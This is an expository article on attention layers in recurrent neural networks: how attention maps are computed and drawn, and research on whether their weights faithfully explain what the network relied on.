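# Attention maps of recurrent neural networks and whether users can read them

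## How a recurrent network with attention works

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a patient's pulse, one element at a time and carries a memory forward from each element to the next. Since 2014, researchers have often added an attention layer to such networks. The layer computes a number for each position in the sequence, called an attention weight, which sets how much that position contributes to the output. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. An attention map displays them over the input as shaded words, a grid or marked time steps, and it looks very much like an account of what the network relied on.

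Many authors have presented the maps this way. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) collected such claims and said that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind them, that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. Most of the tests on recurrent networks date from 2019 to 2021. Following them requires some knowledge of the arithmetic, because much of the dispute depends on what a weight multiplies.

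### Hidden states and gates

The network first replaces every word with a list of numbers, a vector known as the word's embedding. It then goes through these vectors in order. At each position t it computes a new vector, the hidden state hₜ, from the current input xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the traditional form:

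hₜ = g(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the entries of the matrices W and U, and g is a smooth function that keeps the results within fixed bounds, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose values lie between −1 and 1. Before the first word, the hidden state is all zeros. In the sentence "The food was not good", the hidden state at "not" reflects the first four words, and at "good" it reflects all five. It does not store the words separately. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used hidden states of 256 numbers for most of their data sets. Whatever the network uses later from the text so far has to fit into those 256 numbers, whether the text is a tweet or a hospital discharge summary.

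The traditional network replaces its whole hidden state at every step, which makes it hard to train on long sequences. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the network's numbers would change its error. As gradients are passed back through many steps, they sometimes grow very large but mostly shrink towards zero, which makes the effect of a distant word tiny compared with the effects of nearer ones. The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, reduces this problem by adding gates and a second vector, the memory cell cₜ. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, so a 0 removes an entry and a 1 leaves it unchanged. Mohankumar and colleagues start from the standard LSTM, which computes six things at each position.

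| Quantity | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | How much of the old memory stays |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | How much new content enters |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | How much of the memory the hidden state exposes |
| New content | ĉₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c) | What the current step could add |
| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ ĉₜ | Old memory and new content, each cut down by its gate |
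| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | What the rest of the network receives |

Here xₜ is the embedding of the current word, and hₜ₋₁ and cₜ₋₁ are the hidden state and memory cell from the previous step. Each gate has its own matrices W and U and vector b, as does the new content, and training sets their values. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication.

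The most important equation is the one that updates the memory cell. Suppose one entry of the old memory is 0.8 and the new content for that entry is −0.5. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1, the entry becomes 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, so most of the old value remains. If the gate values are swapped, the entry becomes 0.08 − 0.45 = −0.37. Because the cell adds new content to old instead of replacing it, an entry can last for many steps, and the gradient has a more direct path back to the word that produced the entry.

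The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a 2014 design by Cho and colleagues, does without the separate memory cell and has two gates, an update gate zₜ and a reset gate rₜ. Each is a σ of the current input and the previous hidden state, as in the LSTM. The hidden state is then a blend of its own previous value and a candidate h̃ₜ:

h̃ₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

When the reset gate is close to 0, a GRU computes the candidate state as if the current word were the first in the sequence. The update gate sets how much of each entry in the new state comes from the candidate, and the rest comes from the old state, so an entry that is 30% new is 70% old. An LSTM sets these two amounts independently, and its output gate lets it hold information in memory without exposing it. A GRU exposes its full state because it has no output gate.

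Chung and colleagues compared the designs on music and raw speech, using networks of roughly equal size. On one of the two speech sets, the average error on unseen data (a negative log-probability, so lower is better) was 6.44 for the traditional network, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM. On the other set, which had much longer sequences, the figures were 7.62, 0.88 and 1.26. The music results were similar across designs. Gates clearly helped with speech, but neither gated design was better overall. Choosing between them changes little in the set-up for attention maps, since both produce one hidden state per position, which the attention layer takes as input.

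### Reading in both directions

When a recurrent network reads a sentence from left to right, its third hidden state cannot reflect the fourth word. This is a handicap in translation, so Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, ran two recurrent networks over the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and concatenated their hidden states at each position. This gave them a vector for each word that summarised both what came before it and what came after. When both networks are LSTMs, the combination is called a BiLSTM. Many later tests of attention use a BiLSTM as the encoder, which is the part that turns the input sequence into a sequence of vectors.

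In "The food was not good", the forward state at "food" reflects "The food". The backward state at the same position, computed from the end of the sentence, reflects "good", "not", "was" and "food". The joined state therefore depends on all five words, as it does at every other position. Recurrent networks represent recent inputs better than remote ones, so Bahdanau and colleagues expected each joined state to mainly reflect the words around its own position. Still, as Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) point out in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, a weight on such a state refers to the word in its context, not to the word alone.

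### The attention layer

The attention layer began as a fix for a problem in machine translation. In earlier recurrent translators, an encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder, a second recurrent network, wrote the translation from that vector. Quality dropped quickly as sentences got longer, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the single vector was the cause. Their network keeps all the encoder's hidden states and computes a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation.

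"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" reports tests of attention on translation from English into French. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the 50-word network without attention. The main benefit of attention was better translation, but people could also inspect its weights, and the paper includes several grids of them.

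A translator needs a new set of weights for every word it writes. A classifier, say one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, gives a single answer and needs only one set. In either case the calculation has three steps, and the first gives each hidden state a score:

eₜ = v · tanh(W₁ hₜ + W₂ q)

This is the additive form. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v are learned in training. The query vector q represents what the hidden states are matched against. In translation it is the decoder's state just before the next word, and in question answering it is the encoded question. A classifier with a single text has nothing to match against, and Mohankumar and colleagues leave the query out. A common alternative score is the scaled dot product, hₜ · q / √m, where m is the length of the vectors. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both scores and found the results generally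 comparable.

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The second step, the softmax function, turns them into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

In the third step the layer multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

context vector = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

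A final layer computes the output from the context vector, for instance the probability that a review is positive.

For example, the three words of the review "dreadful slow service" might have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the hidden states had only two entries each, say (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the context vector would be (0.76, 0.33).

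The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. Because the weights have a fixed total, raising one word's score lowers the weights of the others. If the score of "dreadful" rises from 2 to 3, its weight rises to 0.84, while "slow" falls to 0.11 and "service" to 0.04, although their own scores have not changed. Since an exponential is never zero, every word gets some weight, however faint it looks on a map.

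Training usually adjusts v, W₁ and W₂ together with the rest of the network, solely to improve the output and without labels for which words matter. It does not reward attention weights that make sense to a human reader, though such weights may still arise. The word "attention" can mislead, since the layer computes a weighted average.

### Where recurrent networks stand in 2026

The Transformer, a 2017 design, drops recurrence and relates all positions to one another through many attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Transformers overtook recurrent networks in translation, the task for which Bahdanau and colleagues built theirs, and then became the backbone of language models. Faster training was a large part of the reason. An LSTM must compute its hidden states in order, while a Transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once.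 LSTMs and GRUs are still used for time series and clinical records, though how widely is harder to say.

Recurrence has returned to language models in a new form. A recurrent layer's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a Transformer's grows with the square of the length. Newer recurrent layers have simpler, linear updates that allow parallel training, unlike the LSTM's. But their memory has a fixed size, and they are poor at copying and recalling exact passages, so developers combine them with ordinary attention layers. In Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, three out of four layers are a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. Merrill and colleagues report that it matched a largely comparable Transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% less training text.

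Much larger models have done the same. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developers' announcement on Kimi's website ranked it behind only the strongest proprietary models of the time. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear. The central layer in both models, Kimi Delta Attention, is recurrent despite its name. Du (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, presents it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet that makes better use of a limited RNN memory. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, describes five small open models in which 80% of the layers are recurrent and 20% use full attention.

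The developers of Mellum 2, a model for completing code inside a programmer's editor, tested hybrids but did not keep them. Every hybrid they tested was markedly slower on short inputs than a pure attention model of equal size, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix of fixed size, updates it at each word and multiplies it by a query to get its output. Unlike an LSTM with attention on top, it has no softmax over positions, so it does not directly produce a row of weights to display over the text. Findings about the attention maps of LSTMs and GRUs therefore need further tests before they can be applied to the new hybrids.

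### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

When people ask whether an attention map is a good explanation, they may mean whether it is faithful, plausible or intelligible. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's output depended on. For attention weights, Mohankumar and colleagues take this to mean that a higher weight should go with a greater effect on the prediction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. An attention map is intelligible if its intended reader draws correct conclusions about the model from it.

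Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the first two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

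Even if people work better with the map in front of them, that also doesn't show that they understand how the network reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would catch more errors, but they would be wrong about how the system reached every one of its answers.

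Intelligibility is the least settled of the three notions. The nearest established test is forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg take from Doshi-Velez and Kim. People see the input and the explanation, without access to the model, and try to predict the model's answer. This tests only one kind of correct conclusion and omits others, such as what the model would do if a word were missing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects plausibility as a goal, arguing that persuasion is the explainer's aim, while the user needs to understand the steps behind the decision.

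Faithfulness has a firmer definition but is hard to measure because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem, with results that can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no question with how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs.

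In the Yelp reviews that Mohankumar and colleagues studied, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the text and received 28.6% of the attention. A map that shades a full stop more darkly than the word "delicious" is hardly plausible. It could still be faithful if the network based its verdict mainly on the hidden state at the full stop, which may hold a summary of the whole sentence. In that case, a reader who knows how hidden states work would read the map correctly, while a restaurant owner might conclude from the same shading that the program judges reviews by their punctuation.

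## How attention weights are turned into pictures

The attention layer outputs a list of numbers, called weights. Turning them into a picture, such as a shaded restaurant review, takes five steps. A designer extracts the weights from the network, chooses which to show, rescales them, turns each into a shade or other mark, and lays the marks over the input. The choices made at each step can change what a reader concludes, even though the network and its output stay the same.

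### From numbers to marks

The network already computes the attention weights, so a program only has to save them. But the program usually doesn't save the hidden states, so the map shows only one of the two things the context vector is computed from.

A network may compute many sets of attention weights for the same text. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, built a classifier that computes 30 sets for each text from the hidden states of a BiLSTM. Each set gives its own context vector, so different sets can emphasize different parts of a sentence. The designer can draw 30 maps, or add up the sets and draw one. The single map is easier to read, but a word that takes all the weight in one set and almost none in the other 29 gets only about 0.03 of the total weight. The classifier's next layer receives the 30 vectors separately and may depend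 heavily on the vector from that one set.

The choice of texts matters too. To illustrate their network's predictions of Yelp star ratings, Lin and colleagues picked ten reviews at random from those where the predicted rating had a probability above 0.8. The network's accuracy on the whole test set was 64%, so these maps show predictions made with higher confidence than usual.

Rescaling is necessary because weights get small in long texts. In a review of 150 words, the average weight is below 0.007, which would be almost invisible on a scale where 1 is full colour. A designer can divide every weight by the largest one, or use min–max scaling, which subtracts the smallest weight from each and divides the result by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The table applies both methods to two invented sets of weights.

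| Word | Nearly flat weights | Divided by largest | Min–max | Uneven weights | Divided by largest | Min–max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| food | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| was | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| not | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| good | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the largest weight preserves the ratios, so the flat set still looks flat, but all its words turn dark. Min–max scaling makes the flat set look peaked. "Good" gets full colour and "The" gets none, although their weights differ by only 0.03. The uneven set, in which "good" has 58 times the weight of "The", produces exactly the same picture. A reader could tell the two apart only if the designer printed the original weights next to the map.

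The next choice is the visual encoding, the graphic property that represents each weight. In *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016) considered several encodings for text models in general. They found that text of varying size is often hard to read, underlines look busy, and bold and italics can show only a few levels. Colour worked well in their preliminary trials, though it may not work for colour-blind readers.

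Handler and colleagues also used positive and negative numbers to colour text, in a program that identifies languages. A character was red if it favoured English and blue if it favoured another language, which helped them see that the ending of "lmao" pushed tweets towards Portuguese. Attention weights are never negative, so the shade of a word on an attention map doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the predicted rating. A dark "good" means that the word's hidden state makes up a large share of the average.

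Laying the marks over the input is simple for one short text. If the weights connect two texts, such as a question and a long paragraph, a grid soon becomes too big for the screen and lines between the words overlap. In *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Dong, Wu and colleagues compress the paragraph into a row of small rectangles. They colour each rectangle by its word's highest weight for any question word, and draw a line between two words only if the weight is above 0.5. This is much easier to read, but a pair at 0.49 gets no line, and a word that strongly matches one question word gets the same colour as a word that strongly matches several.

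### Grids for translation

A translation model has a separate set of weights for each word it produces, so a grid is a natural way to show them. In the grids that Bahdanau and colleagues published, the English source words run across and the French translation runs down. Each row shows the weights for one French word, which sum to 1. Black is 0 and white is 1 in every grid, so a given shade of grey means the same weight in all of them.

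The reader picks a French word and looks along its row for bright cells. A bright diagonal means the two languages put the words in the same order. Where the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright cells run backwards, because the first French word, "zone", matches the last English word, "Area". In another sentence it translated "the man" as "l'homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both English words. That makes sense, because the form of the French article depends on the word after it.

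A finished grid labels each row only with the word the network chose, but the row's weights can also reflect words it never wrote. This is because the decoder computes the weights before it chooses the word. Lee, Shin and Kim (2017), in *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, gave a recurrent English–Korean translator a sentence beginning "As a bass player, he is". The Korean version could start with the word for "bass" or the word for "he", and the weights were 0.14 on "bass" and 0.07 on "he". Lee and colleagues conclude that such weights look like a mixture of the alignments for several possible translations.

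The program can also search for the weights that would make the chosen word as probable as possible and redraw the picture with them. The new picture is tidier and easier to interpret, but it shows weights that the network did not compute when it translated the sentence.

### Regions of an image

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to image captions. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of vectors. An LSTM then writes the caption and computes 196 weights for each word, one per vector. The weights apply to parts of an image rather than to recurrent hidden states, but the decoder is recurrent, as in translation.

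To draw the map for a word, Xu and colleagues enlarge the grid 16 times in each direction, blur it and lay it over the photograph, with white marking high weights. The reader checks whether each word's bright patch falls on the thing the word names. Xu and colleagues report that the patches match human intuition very well, and they use the maps to work out why some captions were wrong, including one about a woman holding a clock.

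The blur hides how coarse the weights are. Each weight covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels on the map, but the vector it applies to depends on a larger area of the image, which overlaps heavily with the areas for neighbouring vectors. Pixels outside a bright patch can therefore also influence the word.

The maps also omit a gate. Before the LSTM uses the context vector, the network multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the decoder's previous hidden state. If that number is 0.1, the context vector shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the map looks just as bright. Finally, training included a penalty that encouraged the network to spread its weights evenly across the image over the course of a caption. This penalty may cause some of the movement from region to region.

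### Shaded sentences and words

A map of a long review needs to show both which sentences and which words have high weights. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with one attention layer for words and another for sentences. A bidirectional GRU reads the words of a sentence, and the first attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states to produce a vector for that sentence. A second bidirectional GRU reads the sentence vectors, and the second attention layer combines its hidden states in the same way into a vector for the document. The network computes the rating from this vector. On Yelp reviews from 2013, its accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 67.0% for the same design with equal weights at both levels.

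Yang and colleagues' map puts each sentence on its own line, with red for the sentence's weight and blue for the weights of its words. Word weights sum to 1 within each sentence, so the word in a one-word sentence always has a weight of 1, however little the sentence matters. Multiplying each word's weight by the sentence's weight would fix this but make words in minor sentences disappear, so Yang and colleagues multiply by the square root of the sentence's weight instead.

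Suppose two words each have a weight of 0.5 within their sentences, and the sentences have weights of 0.64 and 0.04. Multiplying word weight by sentence weight gives 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of 16 to 1. The map shows 0.40 and 0.10, a ratio of 4 to 1. Readers can safely compare shades of blue within a sentence, but between sentences the shades understate the difference.

One of the published maps shows a favourable review whose writer normally dislikes scallops. The sentence about disliking them has little weight, and Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the network used context to classify the review as positive. The map is consistent with that reading but doesn't test it, since a sentence can get a low weight for other reasons. Their plots of the word "good" over the whole test set are better evidence that context matters. The weights for "good" were mostly low in one-star reviews and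 rose with the rating, while the weights for "bad" did the opposite.

### Events in time

When the input is a series of events, the map marks each event with a shade or a bar along a time axis. The events may be readings from a machine, messages in a chat or hospital visits, as in RETAIN, a network for patient records. Some networks compute a new output after every event, along with new weights for all the events so far, so a map made at the end shows only the last set of weights.

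This caused a practical problem for Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*. They worked on customer-service chats in which an automated assistant hands the customer over to a human agent if the conversation gets stuck. The agent then has to find out quickly what went wrong while the customer waits. They trained a hierarchical attention network, with LSTMs instead of GRUs, to decide after each customer message whether to hand over. They used 7,754 conversations from two airlines, of which 1,268 were labelled as needing a human. The network found about 76% of these, and about 88% of its handovers were correct.

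They planned to shade the customer's messages by weight for the agent. In some conversations, however, all the messages had nearly the same weight at the moment of handover, so the map had nothing to point out. To measure how flat a set of N weights is, Freeman and colleagues use

α = N − 2^H, where H = w₁ log₂(1/w₁) + … + w_N log₂(1/w_N)

H is the entropy of the weights. If all the weights are equal, 2^H is N and α is 0. If one message has all the weight, α is N − 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, 20% of the escalated conversations would count as flat, but so would weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which the researchers considered clearly uneven. They chose 0.18 after inspecting samples of 100 conversations, which left 138 flat conversations, or 10.9%.

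A fixed cutoff treats short and long conversations differently. Two messages with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 have an α of 0.16 and count as flat. Ten messages, five with a weight of 0.08 and five with 0.12, have an α of 0.20 and don't count as flat, although most people would probably see their weights as flatter.

The remedy uses the earlier sets of weights. Freeman and colleagues had noticed that weights often shifted as a conversation went on, and that a map could be uneven after two messages and flat after three. They therefore check each message for three kinds of change:

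- The whole set of weights switches between flat and uneven when the message arrives.
- The message's own value changes by at least 0.095 when a later message arrives.
- Its value changes by at least 0.124 per step, on average, over the rest of the conversation.

The last two checks use the attention scores from before the softmax. A message gets a third of full colour for each kind of change, so there are four possible shades. In one six-message conversation about a reservation, the original map was flat. The new map was darkest at the fourth message, where the customer asked for the status again and included a booking code. The method took 0.9 milliseconds per conversation on a laptop, because the network had already computed all the weights.

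The formula counts the three kinds of change equally, although they were not equally informative. Changes in a message's value after a single new message coincided with escalation in 766 of 4,563 cases (17%), while changes averaged over the conversation did so in 1,098 of 2,536 (43%). A switch from flat to uneven weights coincided with escalation in 45% of cases, and a switch from uneven to flat in only 8%.

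To evaluate the new maps, Freeman and colleagues dropped the flat conversations that the network had misclassified, which left 85. Three reviewers who had never used the assistant rated how well each map highlighted the messages that led to escalation, from 0 to 10. Freeman and colleagues call the average rating of 6 adequate, but it is hard to interpret without ratings of flat or randomly shaded maps for comparison. It also measures plausibility, since the reviewers judged whether they agreed with the shading without knowing what the network had used.

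A more basic problem is that a flat map may accurately show an attention layer that averaged the messages almost equally. The new map instead shows where the weights moved earlier in the conversation. Freeman and colleagues told the reviewers that darker messages supposedly had more influence on the decision, and a human agent would probably assume the same.

The maps may be more useful to developers. In a conversation about travelling with pets, the message "live animal embargos" was shaded dark. Customers who want a human often ask for a "live" representative, so Freeman and colleagues suspected that the network was reacting to "live" regardless of its meaning. They could have tested this by replacing the word and running the network again.

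### Editing the weights

Some tools let the user change the weights and watch the output. *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one built for two tasks. In language inference, a network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In reading comprehension, it finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. The comprehension network uses LSTMs, but the inference network has no recurrent layers, so the editing examples below that use it are only indirect evidence about recurrent networks.

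The tool shows the weights between two sentences as lines of varying thickness and as a grid. For a whole paragraph, it shows each sentence as a coloured bar with one block per word, and the user can select a bar to see that sentence in detail. The bars use min–max scaling, so the word with the highest weight always gets the colour at the top of the scale, even if its weight is only slightly higher than the others.

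In one example, the first sentence is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the second is "A woman is drinking green tea". The inference network wrongly classified the second as following from the first, and the map showed a high attention weight between the two occurrences of "green". When the user set that weight to zero, the network's output changed to neutral, the correct answer.

*NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the editing in more detail. The user clicks on a cell of the grid and moves a slider, and the tool rescales the rest of the row so that the row still sums to 1. If a row has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the user sets the first to 0, the others become 0.75 and 0.25. Because the edit removes one link and also strengthens the others, a change in the answer may come from either.

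Users can also change a recurrent translator's output by dragging its attention weights. A tool built by Lee and colleagues lets them do this while the network is translating. In one example, the sentence describes a bass player's "highly distinctive tone". With high weights on "highly" and "tone", the network favoured a Korean word for tone of voice. With a high weight on "distinctive", it favoured the word for timbre, which is a better translation of "tone" for a musical instrument, even though the added weight was on a different word.

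Five doctoral students in language processing tried the inference tool for 30 minutes each. Most said it helped them refine their questions and find possible problems in the network, but some thought it gave too little guidance to people without a deep understanding of the model. One student found a wrong answer that stayed wrong after he corrected the attention weights, and another case where the network answered correctly with wrong weights.

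In a similar case, Liu and colleagues used two nearly identical sentences about a child making a snowball, one with "pile of snow" and the other with "heap of snow". The network failed to classify one as following from the other, and the map showed that it had not matched "pile" with "heap". Raising the attention weight between those words moved the answer only to the boundary between neutral and the correct label. They suspected that the problem was in the vectors for the two words, which changing the attention weights cannot fix.

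## Why a weight on a hidden state is not a weight on a word

An attention map shades words, but the attention layer applies its weights to hidden states. The map can safely be read as a ranking of words only if each hidden state mainly represents the word at its own position. Bahdanau and colleagues expected something close to this and described a weight as the probability that the network translated an output word from a particular source word. Later researchers measured what hidden states contain and found a much looser match between states and words.

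### How information spreads between positions

Suppose an LSTM reads "The food was not good" from left to right. At "not" it writes −0.8 into one entry of its memory cell. At "good" the forget gate for that entry is 0.9, so the entry still contains −0.72 from "not". The network can now put nearly all its attention on the hidden state at "good" and correctly classify the review as negative. The attention map then shows almost no weight on "not", although the classification depends on it.

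Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured this kind of spread in BiLSTM classifiers. For each hidden state, they computed how strongly a small change in each word's embedding would affect the length of the state vector. They converted these effects into shares that sum to 1 and computed their entropy, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means every word has the same influence. The average was 0.71 for IMDb film reviews, 0.75 for newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and 0.93 for SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews. In a 17-word sentence, the value would be 0.93 if 14 words shared all the influence equally.

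They also compared the ranking of positions by attention weight with rankings by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across the three data sets, τ was between 0.77 and 0.80 when the gradients measured the importance of hidden states, but only between 0.24 and 0.36 when they measured the importance of words. Some of the agreement with hidden states arises because the layer multiplies each state by its weight. A small change to a state with a weight of 0.6 has six times the direct effect on the context vector of the same change to a state with a weight of 0.1. The drop from hidden states to words is more informative because it shows how much less the weights agree with the gradients when a reader treats them as weights on words.

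Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by comparing encoders. They argue that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states.

The context that settles a word's meaning can also move into its hidden state. In *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) found that when networks translated ambiguous nouns, those nouns received more attention than other nouns did. They had expected more attention to go to the surrounding words, and concluded that the encoder had already put the necessary context into the hidden states. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tests this more directly, with a classifier that predicts whether a vector for the noun matches a possible translation. The hidden states contained a lot of information about the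 noun's sense, even in the encoder's first layer. Both papers cover Transformers too, so they aren't evidence about recurrent encoders alone. But they suggest that when "bank" is dark on a map and "river" is pale, "river" may still have determined the translation through the hidden state at "bank".

The same problem arises with time series, and people still overlook it. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) describes a network that predicts how many operating cycles remain before a jet engine fails. Convolutional layers mix the sensor readings of each cycle with those of the two cycles on either side. A BiLSTM then reads a window of 30 cycles, and an attention layer takes a weighted average of its hidden states. On the heatmaps of five test engines, the last five to ten cycles have the highest weights,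 and the paper offers these heatmaps to maintenance engineers as a cycle-by-cycle explanation of each prediction.

The forward LSTM has read the whole window by the time it reaches cycle 30. The network could base its prediction on how far the readings have drifted since cycle 1 and still put most of its weight on cycle 30, so an engineer can't tell from the heatmap whether the early readings mattered.

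### Translations aligned one word off

The spread of information is easier to notice in a translation grid, because anyone who knows both languages can check the grid. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles compared the attention weights of recurrent translation models with the output of fast_align, a statistical program that matches words in a sentence with words in its translation. They counted how often the source word with the highest attention weight was also the one fast_align selected.

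| Translation | Same source word | Attention on fast_align's choice |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In the German–English example that Koehn and Knowles published, all the high weights appear to be one position away from the right word, though the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation but had seen similar mismatches with other training data. The aligner also makes mistakes, but random mistakes would be unlikely to shift a whole sentence by one position. Difficulty in matching German and English words can't explain the problem either, since the English–German system scored 77.2%.

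In *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) suspect that the encoder passes the relevant information to neighbouring states. In "das kleine Haus" ("the small house"), for example, the forward state at "Haus" also depends on "kleine". If the decoder can get "small" from that state just as well as from the state at "kleine", training does not favour the state at "kleine", because only the translation is scored. The network may then learn to attend one word to the right of the word being translated throughout.

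To test whether mixing in the encoder makes alignments worse, Tang and colleagues removed the encoder, so that attention applied directly to word embeddings. They measured alignment errors only in Transformers, so they did not directly test the off-by-one pattern in recurrent translators. For German to English, the error rate fell from 0.43 to 0.41, but for Chinese to English it rose from 0.43 to 0.46. The change also made the translations worse and spread the attention over more words, apparently because the network now had to collect context through the attention layer. Taking context out of the vectors therefore changes what the attention layer has to do, as well as what its weights apply to.

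A shift like this would be much harder to spot in a shaded restaurant review. If the weight for "not" ended up on "good", the map would still look reasonable, and readers would have no second language to check it against.

### When the hidden states are nearly alike

If every hidden state summarises much the same text, the states may become similar, and their weighted average then hardly depends on the weights. For example, a three-word review might have hidden states with two entries each, x and y. The output layer computes the score 2x − y, and the logistic function σ turns it into the probability that the review is positive.

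| Hidden states | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1), (1, 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 0.79 | 0.18 |

With the similar states in the first row, the two sets of weights give context vectors of (0.99, 0.92) and (0.99, 0.99), and scores of 1.06 and 0.99. The network's answer would be almost the same, even though one map would have its dark word at the start of the text and the other at the end. Putting all the weight on a single state would still give similar outputs of 0.75, 0.69 or 0.73. With the states in the second row, the context vectors are (0.7, 0.1) and (−0.7, 0.1), and changing the weights reverses the answer.

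Mohankumar and colleagues measure how similar hidden states are with a quantity called conicity. They average the m states of a text, take the cosine similarity between each state and the average, and then average the results:

conicity = (cos(h₁, h̄) + cos(h₂, h̄) + … + cos(hₘ, h̄)) / m, where h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, the conicity is 0.999 for the similar states and 0.33 for the others.

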